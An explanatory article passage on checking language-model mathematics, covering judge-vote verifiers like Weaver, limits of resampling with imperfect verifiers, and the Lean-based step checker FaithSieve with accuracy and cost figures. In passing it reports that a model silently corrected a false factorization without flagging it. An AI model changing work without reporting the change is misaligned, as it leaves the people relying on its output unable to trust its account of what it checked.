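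Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalyzed data released by Weaver's developers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine therefore slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut it by a quarter. A majority vote reinforces the verdict most judges already give, so it helps only where that verdict is right.

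Iyengar also found that the answer Weaver scored highest was correct on only about 43 percent of GPQA questions, which is worse than relying on a single judge call. Lee and colleagues measured 66 percent for Weaver on the same benchmark. The gap between these results is a reason for anyone who wants to use such a system to test it on their own questions first.

### Why more candidates stop helping

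With a perfect verifier, a system can keep generating answers until one is correct. With an imperfect one, this stops working. Let p be the chance that a candidate answer is correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f its false accept rate. A random candidate is accepted with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f. If the system generates N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, then, as Iyengar shows,

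$$P(\text{submitted answer is correct})=\frac{pt}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

The factor in parentheses is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction pt/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. For the verifier in the earlier example, with half the candidates correct, the formula gives 40 percent for one candidate, 70 percent for three and 79.9 percent for ten. The result never exceeds 80 percent, although ten candidates include a correct one 99.9 percent of the time.

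Submitting the candidate with the highest score, as Weaver does, has a similar limit. As the pool of candidates grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. If a few wrong answers score higher than any correct one, a larger pool makes the system more likely to submit one of them.

More attempts can even do harm when a wrong answer is worse than none. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90 percent of candidates correct, and the generator cannot solve the other half. With the same verifier, three candidates per problem give correct answers to 48 percent of the problems and wrong answers to 26 percent. With ten candidates, these figures rise to 49 and 46 percent. Nearly all the easy problems are solved within three tries, so almost every answer accepted later is wrong.

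Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in model-written programs checked by ordinary tests. When they penalized faulty programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried. Iyengar adds that a fixed set of tests catches fewer of a stronger model's mistakes. The tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by a small model, Vicuna-7B, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. A verifier's false accept rate therefore has to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

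Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception. Their false positive rate, f, is close to zero, so the fraction of accepted attempts that are correct, pt/s, is close to 1. An AI prover can therefore submit thousands of attempts to Lean without making the accepted one less trustworthy. This holds only if the formal statement matches the intended claim, because making more attempts doesn't correct a wrong statement.

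### Lean for single steps

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), developed at Peking University and Huawei, applies Lean to a written proof one step at a time. Given a proof with numbered steps, it has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

Lean's verdict on a step is useful only if the formal statement is both local and faithful. Suppose a proof argues from A to B and then from B to C. A Lean proof that A implies C is not local, because it could be valid even if both written steps are wrong. The false factorization that GPT-6 Astra silently corrected for Bastounis and colleagues got through in this way. If someone asks about the factorization alone, Lean can confirm that it is false:

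```lean
example : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, -1 ≤ x → x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h0
```

The proof sets x to 0, where the two sides differ. FaithSieve tries to produce checks like this one automatically:

1. A language model splits each step of the proof into smaller ones, with instructions not to correct anything.
2. For each small step, it writes down the available assumptions and the current goal, before and after.
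3. It rates how suspicious each small step looks and selects the earliest suspicious one, along with a few steps before it. In the olympiad proofs, about five of 16 small steps went on to the next stage.
4. It turns each selected step into an explicit claim, such as "under these assumptions, this equation holds". It may not use a new fact as an assumption until it has checked that fact.
5. Pure arithmetic goes to a calculation program. For anything else, the model writes a Lean statement and scores how well the assumptions, conclusion and overall meaning match the claim. If the score is too low, it revises the statement.
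6. It spends up to ten minutes looking for a Lean proof of the statement, or of its negation if the step looked wrong. If it finds neither, the result counts as inconclusive.
7. FaithSieve names the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is no such step, the model weighs all the evidence and decides.

In one published example, a written proof concludes from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 that a = 4/3. Lean accepted a proof that a is not 4/3. Wang and colleagues then say that the correct value is 4/5, which Lean did not check and which is also wrong. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5.

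### What the Lean evidence added

The researchers tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style and 200 university-level proofs written by GPT-4o. Doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error in each. The table compares FaithSieve, running on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.4 reading each proof once.

| Result | GPT-5.4 alone | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verdict, including the place of the first error: olympiad | 72.3% | 81.4% |
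| Exact verdict: university | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Incorrect proofs accepted: olympiad | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| Incorrect proofs accepted: university | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| Correct proofs rejected: olympiad | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 |
| Correct proofs rejected: university | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |

FaithSieve rejected less than half as many correct proofs as GPT-5.4 alone, but it was no better at catching incorrect ones. It had little room to improve on those, since GPT-5.4 already caught about 95 percent of them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of current models. Lean evidence might help more on harder proofs by newer models, where markers miss many more errors, but nobody has tested FaithSieve on such proofs.

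The faithfulness check was essential, because Lean proofs of the wrong statements made FaithSieve less accurate than it was with no Lean proofs. It gave the exact verdict on 73.4 percent of the olympiad proofs without any Lean or arithmetic evidence, but on only 70.9 percent with that evidence and a disabled or loosened faithfulness check.

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per proof, 137 times as many as a single reading. At the $25 per million tokens assumed earlier for the Fermat project, that is about $3 instead of two cents. Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated reading would do as well with the same number of tokens, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 200 reasoning puzzles. FaithSieve scored 61 percent, a vote among 241 readings scored 51 percent, and the best method without Lean scored 55.5 percent. The puzzles involve arithmetic, swapped objects and matching brackets, which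 suit mechanical checking better than most mathematics does.

The progressive method of Huang and colleagues, which has no formal component, catches more incorrect proofs than FaithSieve but also rejects more correct ones. The two would combine naturally, since the progressive method could flag possible errors and Lean could rule out false alarms.

| Design | What it can judge | Errors that get through | Cost |
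|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of the whole theorem | Claims with a faithful formal statement and a formal proof | Almost none, apart from unfaithful statements | Writing the formal proof, which can take minutes or weeks |
| Weaver | Almost any question with several candidate answers | 12% of chosen answers are wrong | 3,300 scores per question, or 100 from the small model |
| FaithSieve | Written proofs, with Lean evidence for some steps | 4% of incorrect olympiad proofs, 9% of university ones | About 125,000 tokens per proof |
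| Progressive method | Any written proof | 18% of incorrect proofs, with GPT-5-mini | Up to seven readings per proof |

The error figures can't be used to rank the designs because they were measured on different material. Weaver's figure also includes questions for which none of the 100 answers was correct. Weaver has the widest coverage. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) adapts it to judging arrangements of objects in space, a task with no clear statement to prove.

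### Who should check what

Language models should read first, because only they can read everything. They can look for suspicious steps, draft Lean statements and, when a mistake would do little harm, rank candidate answers. Money is better spent on two models from different developers than on ten readings by one model.

Lean should be used to check the claims that other work will depend on, if someone can state them faithfully in Lean with reasonable effort. It should also be used for the routine parts of arguments whose main theorem is too hard to state in Lean, such as algebraic identities, lists of cases that are supposed to be complete, and proposed counterexamples. Lean could catch a sign error like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three papers if the error occurs in an ordinary calculation, even when the theorem is about Weil classes.

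People still have to check the formal statements and definitions, the objections that Lean couldn't settle, and any assumptions about the world outside mathematics. If the main theorem is too hard to state in Lean, they also have to read most of the argument.

### The weak link in a hybrid

In a system like FaithSieve, a language model writes the Lean statement and a language model decides whether it is faithful, so Lean can't catch an unfaithful statement that the model has passed. In the developers' own audit, two experts examined 135 of the Lean statements and judged 20 of them unfaithful. FaithSieve's check had passed 13 of those 20, along with 105 of the 115 faithful ones. So 11 percent of the statements that passed were unfaithful, typically because they had an extra assumption, a weaker conclusion or no real content. If such mistakes are independent, the chance that five passed statements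 are all faithful is 56 percent.

However, these mistakes do less damage than one would expect from the percentages. If Lean accepts an unfaithful statement, it does no harm when the written step was correct, and most steps are. The mistakes are also easier for a person to find, because comparing one sentence of a proof with one Lean statement takes a minute or two, far less than checking all the definitions behind a major theorem. And when Lean confirms a counterexample, a reader can test it on the original sentence without trusting the translation. For example, anyone can set x to 0 in the false factorization and see that it fails.

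Anyone who wants to rely on an acceptance, however, has to read the Lean statements, about five for a typical olympiad proof. Lean provides no evidence for the steps that the model did not select. In a separate audit of 25 incorrect proofs, the selected steps included the first error in 23. In the other two, the model did not select the step with the first error, so Lean could not have caught it.
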